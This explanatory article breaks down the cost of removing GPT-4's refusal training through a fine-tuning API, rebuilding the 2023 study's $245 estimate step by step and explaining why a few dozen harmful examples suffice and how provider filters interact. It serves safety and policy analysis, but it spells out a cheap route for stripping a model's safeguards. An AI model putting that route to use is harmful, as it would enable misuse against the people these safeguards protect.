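# The cost of removing a commercial language model's safeguards by fine-tuning

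## Fine-tuning access and the safeguards it can remove

Companies that sell large language models, such as OpenAI, train them to decline harmful requests. Several also let customers fine-tune a finished model, that is, train it further on a small set of their own examples, which can undo the training to refuse. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the refusals of GPT-4, then the company's most capable model. They estimated that someone else could repeat the work for less than $245, which they called affordable even for personal use. Refusals deter a would-be misuser only if removing them takes more money, skill or risk of detection than that person will accept, and very few people would be put off by a price of $245.

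What a cost figure includes and how long it stays accurate depend on how a model is trained to refuse requests and what customers get when they buy fine-tuning.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next (a token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word), one token is drawn, and the process repeats. A model with only this training, called a "base" model, will continue almost any text. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to the base version of Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, and got harmful answers to about 69% of them. The version that Meta had trained to refuse gave almost no harmful answers.

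Refusal training usually combines two methods. In supervised training, the developer trains the model to imitate answers that people wrote to sample requests, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces its own answers, a scoring system built on human preferences rates them, and further training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. A newer variant, direct preference optimization, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without the scoring system.

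All of these methods change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Refusal behavior is not stored in a separate set of parameters that a developer could lock before giving customers access. Fine-tuning by a customer also changes the model's parameters, or adds new ones that modify the effect of the existing ones.

### What the customer sends, receives and pays

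A fine-tuning API is a paid service through which customers fine-tune a provider's model without ever holding a copy of it. The customer uploads a file of examples, each consisting of a prompt and the answer the model ought to give. In 2023 the only other thing Zhan and colleagues could set was the number of epochs, an epoch being one pass of training over the whole dataset. Services now offer a few more controls, mostly over the size of each adjustment, but the principle has not changed. For every example, the provider's software calculates how improbable the model currently finds the desired answer:

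loss = − Σ log p(answer token *t* | prompt, earlier answer tokens)

It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the sum smaller. Microsoft's cloud service manual, *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, describes a cheaper variant called low-rank adaptation, which trains a much smaller set of numbers instead of all the parameters.

The altered model stays on the provider's servers. The customer receives no file, only an identifier for sending the model prompts, as with the unaltered one. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the service also saves a usable copy of the model at the end of each epoch and keeps the last three, in case an earlier version performs better than the final one.

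Providers mostly bill for fine-tuning by the token, and they count the training data again for each pass, or epoch. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it charged $25 per million training tokens (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). At that price, three epochs on 300 examples of 300 tokens each would use 270,000 billable tokens and cost $6.75. Together AI, which hosts and fine-tunes models for customers, also counts every epoch and adds the tokens of any text the customer sets aside for checking progress.

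Two exceptions to per-token pricing matter when comparing prices. Microsoft charged for fine-tuning by the hour until 2024, when a Microsoft employee posting as AliciaFrame (2024) announced a switch to per-token pricing because customers had struggled to predict their bills. OpenAI still charges by time for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's own attempts, so the bill can't be calculated directly from token counts. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training for its o4-mini model.

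Using a model after fine-tuning costs extra. OpenAI charged $3.75 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for fine-tuned GPT-4o. Microsoft adds an hourly charge while a fine-tuned model is deployed, even if no one prompts it.

### Why a few hundred examples can be enough

Ten harmful examples were enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer most harmful requests, according to *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Ten is also the minimum Microsoft's fine-tuning service accepts. In its manual, Microsoft tells customers that ten examples are too few to influence a model's responses noticeably, and recommends hundreds or thousands. That is probably sound advice for teaching a model a task, but removing refusals seems to take fewer examples.

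It is well established that small datasets can have this effect. Microsoft (2026) reports that a very small amount of training data weakened refusals in all 15 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that its researchers tried, without making the models less useful. In the 2023 study, GPT-4's scores on standard tests also fell only slightly.

It is also fairly clear that the examples do not teach the model harmful knowledge. Stanford HAI point out that their altered models complied with kinds of request that appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data, and they infer that fine-tuning had removed a restraint on behaviour the model was already capable of. This partly explains the mismatch in effort, since the model acquires its knowledge in the first and most expensive stage of training, which the attacker does not have to repeat.

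Much of what looks like a disposition to refuse depends on the first few words of a reply. The best evidence for this comes from Qi and colleagues, who compared two versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. The refusal-trained version opened its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of cases. When the researchers made the base model, which had no refusal training, begin its replies with similar phrases, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. A token-by-token comparison also showed that the two versions' predictions differed most at the start of an answer and much less later on.

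They call this shallow safety alignment and offer an explanation for it. People who write example answers do not naturally write ones that begin by complying and then refuse. RLHF scores only what the model produces, so once its replies reliably open with an apology, training almost never affects what would have followed a different opening.

Refusal training is easy to reverse because the fine-tuning loss is a sum over the tokens of the desired answer. For a refusal-trained model, the opening tokens contribute most to that sum, because the model puts nearly all its probability on an apology and the example contains something else. Training therefore corrects the model's predictions for those tokens most. Qi and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the predictions for the opening tokens changed most, after only a few training steps.

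The remaining explanations are conjecture. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, call the fragility well documented but its cause unclear. They propose that a stock refusal is unlike the rest of the model's language, and is easy to memorize and overwrite. In one experiment they trained a model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal, and in another with an unrelated fixed sentence. The model learned both within about 100 steps, which suggests that it learned the refusal as a string and not as a judgement about the request. Safety answers that addressed each request behaved differently in training and held up better afterwards.

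Safeguards trained with tailored answers held up better, but fine-tuning still weakened them. In tests on Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, training on such answers brought the share of harmful responses down to about 11%, and further fine-tuning raised it back to 70%. If stock phrasing were the main cause, removing it should have preserved more of the protection. The two OpenAI models do not settle the matter either. Most of GPT-4's refusals in the 2023 study were the same sentence, word for word, which fits the proposal, but GPT-3.5's refusals were more varied and also failed after fine-tuning.

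Other researchers examine the network's internals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) finds that the internal signals associated with refusal in Llama-3.1-8B weaken steadily as the model trains on ten harmful examples. It concludes that ordinary forgetting, in which new training erodes old skills, is not enough to explain the loss. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) examines the milder loss of refusals that can follow fine-tuning on harmless data. It lists earlier explanations (badly chosen training settings, or an overlap between the changes a task requires and those that affect safety) and adds another: refusal shares network components with the features behind factual error, so suppressing those features also weakens refusal.

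These accounts may well be compatible. They come largely from open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters, because outsiders can inspect those. Outside researchers have measured the effect in GPT-4, but the explanation of how it happens there is extrapolated from much smaller models.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Besides training a model to refuse harmful requests, a provider can run separate programs around it, including classifiers that label prompts and answers as harmful or harmless and monitoring that looks for abuse across an account. OpenAI said at the GPT-4o launch that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored their use. Microsoft checks both the uploaded training data and the finished model before a customer can deploy it. These safeguards are not stored in the parameters that fine-tuning changes, so a fine-tuning attack,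 meaning fine-tuning done to remove a model's refusals, does not switch them off.

A GPT-4 fine-tuned to stop refusing is still subject to OpenAI's other safeguards as long as it runs on OpenAI's servers. An attacker has to get the training data past the provider's checks, and the prompts and answers past any filters running at the time. These filters also affect the measured success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Researchers who measure it through an API count only the answers that reach them, so their result depends on both the model and the provider's filters when they ran the test.

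Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on rented or owned hardware, paying for machine time instead of a fee per token, and run the result without the outer layer of filters unless they choose to install one. Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning APIs bring closed models much closer to open ones in risk. That seems right for trained refusals but goes too far for the outer layer, because the provider of a closed model can later tighten its filters or withdraw the model, which a developer cannot do once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

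Microsoft's service also fine-tunes some open-weight models, including Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Customers who choose this convenience are also subject to Microsoft's checks.

### Adding up the cost

Zhan and colleagues divided their process into four steps: writing prompts, generating answers to them with another model, filtering out answers that were not harmful, and fine-tuning. With one more term for attempts that come to nothing, the cost of a fine-tuning attack is:

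total = writing prompts + generating answers + sorting them + (training tokens × epochs × price per token) + failed attempts

The first three terms cover the cost of the dataset, which depends on wages and the price of third-party software. Only the fourth, the fine-tuning fee, goes to the provider. Two studies of much the same work can therefore report costs that differ many times over if one includes only the fee and the other includes all four terms. The sum excludes the continuing charges for hosting and using the altered model.

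Published estimates tend to leave out the last term, the expected cost of failed attempts, which can be the largest. Fine-tuning rarely works the first time, even for honest customers, and OpenAI advises them to keep adjusting their data and settings until they are satisfied with the results. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the expected number of failures before the first success is 1/*p* − 1, and their expected cost is *c*(1/*p* − 1). At a fee of $6.75 per attempt and a one-in-four chance of success, that is about $20, three times the fee for the successful run. If a failure means building a new dataset rather than just rerunning the job, *c* also includes the first three terms, and the total rises much faster.

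The identity omits the cost of finding a method. The 2023 estimate is for "replicating our process", so it covers one successful run by somebody who already knows what to do. It leaves out the runs in which the researchers trained GPT-4 on smaller portions of their data to see how much the quantity mattered, and the time six people spent on design and testing. If discovery costs *D*, and *n* people then use the method at a repetition cost of *R* each, the average cost per altered model is *R* + *D*/*n*. Publication increases *n* and lets everyone after the discoverer pay only *R*. *R* is usually the better number for judging how many people could afford an attack, but *D* matters more when judging what it takes to defeat a new model or a new set of checks, and hardly anyone reports it.

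A repetition cost also applies only to the conditions under which it was measured. OpenAI began filtering some harmful prompts after Zhan and colleagues disclosed their findings, and any change that breaks a known method means paying part of the discovery cost again. Sometimes the provider withdraws the service itself. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it restricted access again, to those with recently active fine-tuned models, and after January 6, 2027, it will accept no new jobs even from them.

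## The 2023 GPT-4 study and its $245 bill

Zhan and colleagues released their study in November 2023 and published it in June 2024 at NAACL, a major conference on computational linguistics. Two other groups had recently shown that fine-tuning removes the refusals of weaker models, GPT-3.5 and the open-weight Llama-70B. Zhan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a more capable model, would hold up better.

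The researchers worked with OpenAI's cooperation as a red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's agreement to find weaknesses. They used a fine-tuning service that the public could not yet buy. OpenAI's *New models and developer products announced at DevDay* (2023) describes GPT-4 fine-tuning as an experimental program that developers already fine-tuning GPT-3.5 would be able to apply for, and gives no price. The $245 is therefore an estimate rather than a record of actual spending. Zhan and colleagues estimated what an outsider would pay for each step at public prices, and assumed a price for GPT-4 fine-tuning.

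### From 598 prompts to 340 training pairs

Three undergraduate research assistants read OpenAI's usage policy and wrote 78 requests that violated it, covering nearly every clause. The team added 520 harmful requests that Andy Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year for testing attacks on language models. The researchers set aside 59 of these 598 requests, chosen at random, as a test set.

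The researchers gave the other 539 prompts to an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 70B, and one author sorted the answers into three classes. Fully harmful answers did what the prompt asked without any discouragement, while partially harmful answers did it but advised the user against going ahead. The author discarded the rest, which did not answer the prompt. That left 340 pairs of prompts and answers totaling 87,743 tokens, or about 258 tokens (a little under 200 words) per pair.

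The team fine-tuned both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on these pairs. They used only Llama 2 to generate the answers, which they list as a limitation. It is therefore unclear how much the result depends on the quality of the answers, although those from Llama 2, a weaker model than GPT-4, were evidently good enough.

### Success rates

Zhan and colleagues report that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 6.8% of the 59 test requests (4) before fine-tuning and to 94.9% (56) afterwards. Unaltered GPT-3.5 also answered four, and the researchers considered three of the four to be doubtful violations of OpenAI's policy. The true rate before fine-tuning was probably closer to one request in 59.

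The test is small, but the effect is too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's) are about 86% to 98% for the altered model and about 3% to 16% for the original.

The source of the test requests is a bigger problem. The researchers drew them at random from the same two sources as the training prompts, and the larger source is repetitive. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025) counted 24 entries on a single topic among the 500 in that published set, and removed near-duplicates before using it because repetition can bias results. If a random tenth of such a set is used for testing, it will include two or three of those 24 entries on average, while the rest stay in the training pool. Some of the 59 test requests were therefore probably rewordings of requests the model had trained on. The confidence interval also assumes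 59 independent requests, so it is somewhat too narrow.

The published version of the paper includes a harder test of 16 further requests, more complex and potentially more dangerous than the training prompts. The altered GPT-4 answered 10 of them when asked directly. That is 63%, well short of 95%, though with only 16 requests the confidence interval is very wide (roughly 39% to 82%). It answered the other six after a longer conversation, in which the unaltered GPT-4 kept refusing. Elsewhere, the paper states that altered models tend to refuse requests unlike their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 direct answers. Neither the test result nor that statement is enough on its own, but both suggest that 95% overstates how readily the model would answer an unfamiliar request.

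Zhan and colleagues also counted partially harmful answers as successes, which favored a high success rate. The 95% therefore includes answers that came with a warning. One author collected the answers and another graded them single-blind, which presumably means the grader didn't know which model had produced each one. With only one grader, there is no way to check how often a second person would have agreed.

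### What the altered model could still do

Even a cheap attack is of little use if it ruins the model, so the researchers ran both models on five standard tests before and after fine-tuning. AGIEval uses questions from human admission and qualification exams, MMLU uses multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, GSM8K uses school-level math problems, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a word in a sentence refers to. The researchers used only the informativeness score from TruthfulQA because they did not expect the altered models to be truthful.

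| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (informativeness) | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| AGIEval | 53.3% | 51.4% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| MMLU | 82.0% | 81.3% | 69.0% | 68.7% |
| GSM8K | 37% | 35% | 2% | 3% |
| WinoGrande | 85.1% | 82.1% | 54.9% | 55.2% |

GPT-4 lost between 0.7 and 3 percentage points on four of the five tests. Its gain on TruthfulQA is weak evidence of greater ability, because a model that has stopped declining questions will score higher for informativeness. The study concludes that the altered model nearly matches or outperforms the original. "Nearly matches" seems right, though the losses on four tests may reflect a small real decline. Without error margins, it is hard to tell such a decline from noise. GPT-3.5's math scores are too close to zero to reveal any loss.

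Anyone following this method already has a free model that answers harmful requests, the uncensored Llama that supplies the training answers. Paying to alter GPT-4 makes sense only if the result is more useful than Llama. The study did not run Llama on the five tests, so its best evidence is the comparison with GPT-3.5. Altered GPT-4 beat altered GPT-3.5 by 12 to 32 points on the four tests of ability, for about $61 more in estimated fees.

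### How much data the attack needed

In an appendix, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 again on random subsets of the 340 pairs. Every version gave harmful answers to nearly all the test requests, including the one trained on only a tenth of the data, or about 30 pairs. That version gave more partially harmful answers than the others, so the main effect of the additional data was to remove the warnings.

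The $245 therefore covers about ten times as much data as the headline result needed. The estimate is too high in this respect, and the reconstruction below lets us calculate the difference.

### Rebuilding the bill

The paper gives $135 for writing the prompts, a subtotal of $180 for the three steps that produce the dataset, and a separate fee for training. It does not list the costs of generating and sorting the answers, but it gives the rates for both.

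**Writing the prompts.** The assistants took about an hour to write 78 prompts at $17 an hour, or 22 cents per prompt. The paper then scales the cost up to include the prompts taken from Zou and colleagues, as if somebody had been paid to write those too. It gives a figure of $135, though scaling directly from 78 prompts to 598 gives $130.

An earlier version of the paper, in which Zhan and colleagues reported 69 handwritten prompts instead of 78, may explain part of the gap. If 9 of the 78 went into the test set, 69 handwritten and 470 published prompts would have been left for training, which matches the paper's total of 539. Scaling $17 from 69 prompts to 539 gives $133. The remaining $2 may be due to rounding.

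To estimate the cost of generating the answers, the authors assumed that an A100, a graphics processor that data centers rent out for AI work, costs $6.50 an hour and produces 120 tokens per second. If all 539 answers were about as long as the ones they kept, they would total about 139,000 tokens, which would take 19 minutes and cost $2.09. Counting only the 340 pairs they kept gives $1.32.

Scale AI, a company that supplies human labelling, charged $8 per hundred examples for simple text classification. At that rate, sorting 539 answers costs $43.12. Adding $135 for the prompts and $1 to $2 for generation gives the subtotal of $180.

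The published paper seems to misprint GPT-3.5's training price as $0.080 per 1,000 tokens. At that price, a single pass over the data would cost $7.02, more than three times the $2.10 reported for the whole job. The paper also gives 30 times the price as $0.24, which is correct only if the price is $0.008. The earlier version of the paper has $0.0080, and OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* lists the same price. The extra factor of ten almost certainly appeared during revision, and it did not affect the totals.

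The number of epochs is also an inference. At $0.008 per 1,000 tokens, one pass over the data costs 70 cents, so a bill of $2.10 implies three passes. The researchers may have taken that number from OpenAI's announcement, which uses a three-epoch job to illustrate its prices. They assumed three epochs for the estimate, but may have trained GPT-4 itself for more or fewer.

For GPT-4 the calculation is then:

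87,743 tokens × 3 epochs × $0.24 per 1,000 tokens = $63.17

The paper has $63.18, a difference of one cent that rounding would explain.

| Step | Basis | Recalculated | In the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | $17 for 78, scaled to 598 | $130 | $135 |
| Generating answers | 139,000 tokens at $6.50 an hour | $2 | within subtotal |
| Sorting answers | 539 labels at $0.08 | $43 | within subtotal |
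| Dataset subtotal | | $176 | $180 |
| Training GPT-4 | 263,229 billable tokens | $63 | $63.18 |
| Total | | $239 | under $245 |

The paper's subtotal and fee add up to $243.18, slightly less than the $245 figure. The fee accounts for 26% of the $243.18, and the estimated cost of writing the prompts accounts for 56%.

### How well the figures hold up

The largest item on the bill, the prompts, is also the one a real attacker could most easily have avoided. Zou and colleagues had already published their 520 prompts, and the researchers used them without paying. Counting only the $17 for the assistants' own prompts brings the total down to about $125. The $245 figure estimates what the dataset would cost someone who had to commission all of it.

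The $245 figure could also be too low. Three assistants wrote the prompts, and the paper counts one hour of work, which is correct if that was their combined time. If each of them worked for an hour, writing 598 prompts at the same rate would cost about $390, bringing the total to about $500.

The $43 for sorting is a stand-in, because one of the authors did this work and the paper does not report how long it took. At the assistants' wage, $43 buys about two and a half hours, or 17 seconds per answer. That is enough time to skim a text of under 200 words and see whether it complies, but not to read it carefully. At a minute per answer, the work would take nine hours and cost $153, bringing the total to about $353. A labelling company might also have declined the job because of what the answers contained.

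Generation costs so little that even a large error in estimating it would hardly change the total. Llama 2 70B occupies about 140 gigabytes at the usual precision, and an A100 has at most 80, so running the model uncompressed takes at least two A100s. The study based its estimate on Hugging Face's hosting service. The company's later price list, *Pricing*, has a single A100 at $4 or $6 an hour, depending on the cloud provider. Hugging Face also charges for the time a model takes to start up. Renting two A100s for a full hour at the study's higher rate of $6.50 each would still cost only $13.

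A less visible assumption concerns the share of answers that survived sorting. Someone has to write, answer and label every prompt, including those whose answers end up in the bin, so the cost of a usable pair is the cost of trying one prompt divided by the share kept:

($0.226 + $0.004 + $0.08) / 0.63 ≈ $0.49

If only half as many answers had been usable, each pair would have cost about 98 cents, and the dataset would have cost about $167 more. The lack of a comparison between source models matters most for the bill here.

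By the same formula, the 34 pairs in the appendix's smallest dataset cost about $17 at 49 cents each, and training on them for three epochs at the assumed GPT-4 price adds $6. That total of about $23 would have removed nearly all refusals, though it would have left more warnings in the answers. The researchers learned that so little data was enough only by running the experiment, but readers of the paper would know it from the start.

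### The assumed price of training GPT-4

Zhan and colleagues took the factor of 30 from the ratio of GPT-4's output price to GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 cost $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, and GPT-3.5 cost $0.002, the price set in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023). The ratio for input tokens was 20 until November 2023, when OpenAI cut GPT-3.5's input price and the ratio rose to 30. With a factor of 20, the training fee would have been $42 and the total about $222.

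OpenAI did not price training in proportion to generation. *GPT‑4o and GPT‑4 Fine-Tuning* later listed GPT-4 training at $90 per million tokens, about 11 times GPT-3.5's price. At that rate, the training fee would have been about $24 and the total about $204. The guessed fee was nearly three times as high, but correcting it lowers the total by less than a fifth because the dataset accounts for most of the cost.

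In November 2023, access was a greater obstacle than price for a would-be attacker, because OpenAI decided who could fine-tune GPT-4 and an attacker could not buy a place in the program. The cost estimate was more immediately relevant to GPT-3.5, which any developer could fine-tune and for which the same method comes to $182. However, the paper's table of success rates has no separate entry for fine-tuned GPT-3.5, so the result for that model is documented less precisely.

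### Costs outside the estimate

A failed run on the full dataset would have added another $63 at the assumed price and brought the total to $306, even if the data needed no changes. The paper does not report how many runs failed, if any, so the expected cost of failure is unknown. The additional runs in the appendix all succeeded, which suggests that the method was fairly reliable once the researchers had worked it out, at least against OpenAI's checks at the time.

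Those checks added nothing to the bill either, because the study's training examples still got through OpenAI's new filters at the time of writing.

Labelling 59 answers to test the result costs $4.72 at Scale AI's price. An attacker who only wants to know whether the model has stopped refusing could skip the labels and try a few requests. Discovering the method presumably cost far more, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for part of that research.

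In November 2023, OpenAI charged $0.006 per 1,000 output tokens to run a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, three times the price of the ordinary model. It later listed fine-tuned GPT-4 at $45 per million input tokens and $90 per million output tokens. At those rates, a thousand exchanges as long as the average training pair would cost at most $23. Requests that the model answers only after a longer conversation cost more, because the customer pays for the earlier turns again with each new message.

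## The cost of making and sorting the training data

Zhan and colleagues estimated that the dataset cost $180 and the training $63, so data made up 74% of the total. For GPT-3.5, which cost only $2.10 to train, the share was 99%. About $178 of the $180 would have paid people to write prompts and sort answers, and the other $2 would have paid for computing. The cost of the same dataset today therefore depends mostly on how much of that work still needs people.

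### Writing the prompts

The price of a prompt is a wage divided by a rate of output:

cost per prompt = hourly wage / prompts written per hour

The 2023 estimate of 22 cents per prompt assumes that assistants paid $17 an hour write one every 46 seconds. Zhan and colleagues call writing the prompts the hardest step to price, because the prompts have to be good. The cost depends heavily on writing speed. At three minutes per prompt and the same wage, each prompt costs 85 cents and all 598 cost about $508.

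The estimated cost is nearly the same with a 2026 wage as with the 2023 one. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) paid German speakers £9 an hour to label social media comments. Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants to researchers, charged a third on top, bringing the total to $16 an hour at the paper's exchange rate. At that rate, 598 prompts written at the assistants' pace would cost $123, compared with $130 at $17 an hour.

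Published research datasets have lowered this cost far more than any change in wages could. Safety researchers publish sets of harmful requests so that different groups can test models on the same questions, and anyone can copy a public set for free. Most of the prompts in the 2023 study came from such a set. If all of them had, the study would have avoided the $135 writing cost, and the dataset would have cost about $45.

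The published set of prompts in the 2023 study was free but repetitive. Providers can also read public sets, which makes those requests the easiest to recognize in an upload. Keeping the sets private would add at most $135 to the cost of the attack, and safety researchers would lose their common tests.

### Generating the answers

Zhan and colleagues priced this step by machine time, while most hosted inference now sells by the token. Their figures convert as follows:

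$6.50 per hour / (120 tokens per second × 3,600 seconds) = $15.05 per million tokens

The study's price per token was about twenty times the market price for a standard model of the same size. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in the field, lists Llama 2 70B Chat at $0.76 per million tokens in December 2023. The gap probably arises because a hosting company runs many customers' requests on one machine at once and divides the cost among them, whereas 120 tokens a second is roughly what a machine produces for a single user. Hosts quote these shared prices for popular models in their standard form. The study used a modified Llama, so the price of a whole machine was a reasonable basis for its estimate.

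Both kinds of price have since come down. DeepInfra, which hosts open-weight models, listed an A100 at $1.49 an hour in November 2026. At 120 tokens a second, that is $3.45 per million tokens. Part of the gap between $1.49 and $6.50 reflects a difference between companies rather than a fall over time, since Hugging Face, whose service the study priced, later charged $4 or $6 for the same processor.

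Per-token prices for open-weight models vary considerably between hosts. DeepInfra's most expensive model in Meta's Llama 3 family cost 10 cents per million input tokens and 32 cents per million output tokens, and its cheapest cost 2 and 4 cents. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, charged 65 cents per million tokens for both input and output on Llama 3.3 70B in April 2026. Later that year, DigitalOcean's *Inference Pricing* listed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at 10 cents for input and 70 cents for output.

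The cheapest of these are roughly as capable as the 2023 study's model, Llama 2 70B Chat, on at least one test. In Epoch AI's data, Llama 3.1 8B scores 71% on MMLU, and Llama 2 70B Chat scores somewhere between 68% and 86%. MMLU is a poor measure of the quality of long written answers, but a buyer who wanted to be surer of that quality could use a 70-billion-parameter model for well under a dollar per million tokens.

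All 539 answers came to about 139,000 tokens, which cost $2.09 at the study's rate and would cost 9 cents at DigitalOcean's price for Llama 3.3 70B. This 23-fold reduction would save about $2, less than 1% of the study's total cost.

### How fast inference prices fall

Published estimates of how fast the price of using language models is falling differ by a factor of several hundred, largely because they hold different things constant. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given test score at each date. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method but measured the cost of running the whole test, which rises when a model writes more before answering. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) fitted curves to list prices within three price bands, without adjusting for capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026)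 built a price index like those that statistical agencies use for computers, with a measure of capability drawn from 64 benchmarks.

| Source | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall, as a factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest price per token at a fixed test score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cheapest test run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 |
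| Du | List prices of cheap models | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 |
| Zhu | List prices adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 |

Gundlach and colleagues say they find slower declines than Epoch AI because they count the extra tokens that recent models use, leave out the early period when prices may have dropped unusually fast, and have many more models for each test. Epoch AI reports that its fastest trends all began after January 2024 and may not last. But as recently as September 2026, it put the current decline at 13 times a year. Zhu says this estimate is of the cost of completing tasks, and that his own task data are too thin to test it.

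Du's headline figure is a 600-fold fall in price, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. The figure compares an expensive model with a cheap one, so part of the fall reflects the choice of models rather than a general drop in prices. Du's curve for cheap models, in which prices halve every 1.1 years, explains only 19% of the variation.

Zhu's main estimate is that his price index falls by 40% a year, with a wide 95% interval from about 10% to 59%. Nearly all the decline comes from new models that offer more ability at a similar price, while individual models get only about 7% cheaper a year. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

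The slower rates of price decline look more accurate for the weak models that matter here. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on a science test and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A rough check with named models also suggests a slower rate. The price fell by a factor of 1.8 a year between Llama 2 70B Chat, at 76 cents in December 2023, and Llama 3.1 8B, at DigitalOcean's 19.8 cents in April 2026. With DeepInfra's cheapest Llama 3 model, presumably also Llama 3.1 8B, the factor is about 3.2 a year up to November 2026. Even if inference prices stopped falling, generating the data would still cost only cents.

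### Paying people to sort the answers

Buyers can get text labelled in several ways. On a task platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, the buyer posts the job, sets the pay and checks the results. A managed vendor such as Scale AI returns finished labels at a price per item. Buyers who need trained judgement can recruit specialists. However, *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compared experts, students, crowdworkers and language models, warns that few experts are available and that large-scale expert labelling would be costly.

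The price of a label depends on the length of the text, the number of people who read each item and how many of their answers the buyer has to throw away. *CrowdAgent* (2025) cites two published pricing schemes. NetEase Youling, a Chinese platform, charged 1.5 cents for a simple item, while another scheme charged 11 cents per 50 tokens, which would come to 57 cents for an average pair from the 2023 study. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) reports prices for the harder task of judging whether "they" in a sentence refers to one person or several. The table applies each price to the 539 answers that Zhan and colleagues had to sort.

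| Price | What it bought | Per item | For 539 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetEase Youling, in *CrowdAgent* | Simple item | $0.015 | $8 |
| Scale AI, 2023 | Text classification | $0.08 | $43 |
| Prolific, in Hakimi and colleagues | Short comment, one to six readers | $0.083 | $45 |
| Crowdworkers, in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | All examples paid for | $0.41 | $221 |
| Crowdworkers, in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Example with three readers | about $0.55 | $295 |
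| Per-token scheme, in *CrowdAgent* | 258 tokens | $0.57 | $306 |
| Students, in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | All examples | $0.69 | $371 |
| Crowdworkers, in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | Usable examples only | $0.93 | $503 |

The 8 cents in the 2023 estimate is near the bottom of this range. It matches what Hakimi and colleagues paid, but their comments had a median length of 14 words, compared with almost 200 for a training pair. Their six workers made about 8,150 separate judgements at 5 cents each in 26 paid hours, or one every 11 or 12 seconds. Reading a full answer takes several times as long, which is another reason to think $43 is too low.

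Discarding work can more than double the price per usable example. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay all of them and kept only the reliable workers' answers, which raised the effective price to $93.33. The students, at $68.75, were cheaper per usable example. The prices per 100 correct labels, $59.82 for the crowdworkers and $85.13 for the students, imply accuracy of about 69% and 81%.

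Crowdworkers may use large language models (LLMs) to label data, so a buyer who doesn't guard against this may pay human rates for LLM labels. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a comparison of human and LLM labellers, the researchers disabled copying and pasting to stop crowdworkers from using an LLM.

Reading this material can also cause psychological harm, which these prices hardly reflect. Hakimi and colleagues mention that harm to workers as a reason to prefer automatic labelling, yet they paid Prolific's ordinary rate for reading hostile comments about immigrants. Zhan and colleagues warned their three assistants about possible exposure to harmful content before the work began. An attacker who sorts answers alone owes no one a duty of care and pays nothing for the strain.

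An attacker probably could not have bought labels at Scale AI's price either. Zhan and colleagues never tested whether the company would accept the job. Unlike a safety team, an attacker would have to invent a reason for having a file of harmful answers, and the vendor's staff would read those answers. An attacker would realistically have to rely on unpaid labor or software to label them.

### Sorting them with a classifier

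A classifier can be a small program trained for one task or a general language model with written instructions. For a model that charges by the token, the cost is:

cost = items × tokens per item × price per token

For 539 answers of 258 tokens each at 5 cents per million input tokens:

539 × 258 × $0.05 / 1,000,000 = $0.007

That is under one cent, about 1/6,000 of the $43 cost of human labels. Several small open-weight models on DeepInfra's list cost 5 cents. In November 2026, OpenAI listed the same price for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, though apparently as a half-price rate for slower service.

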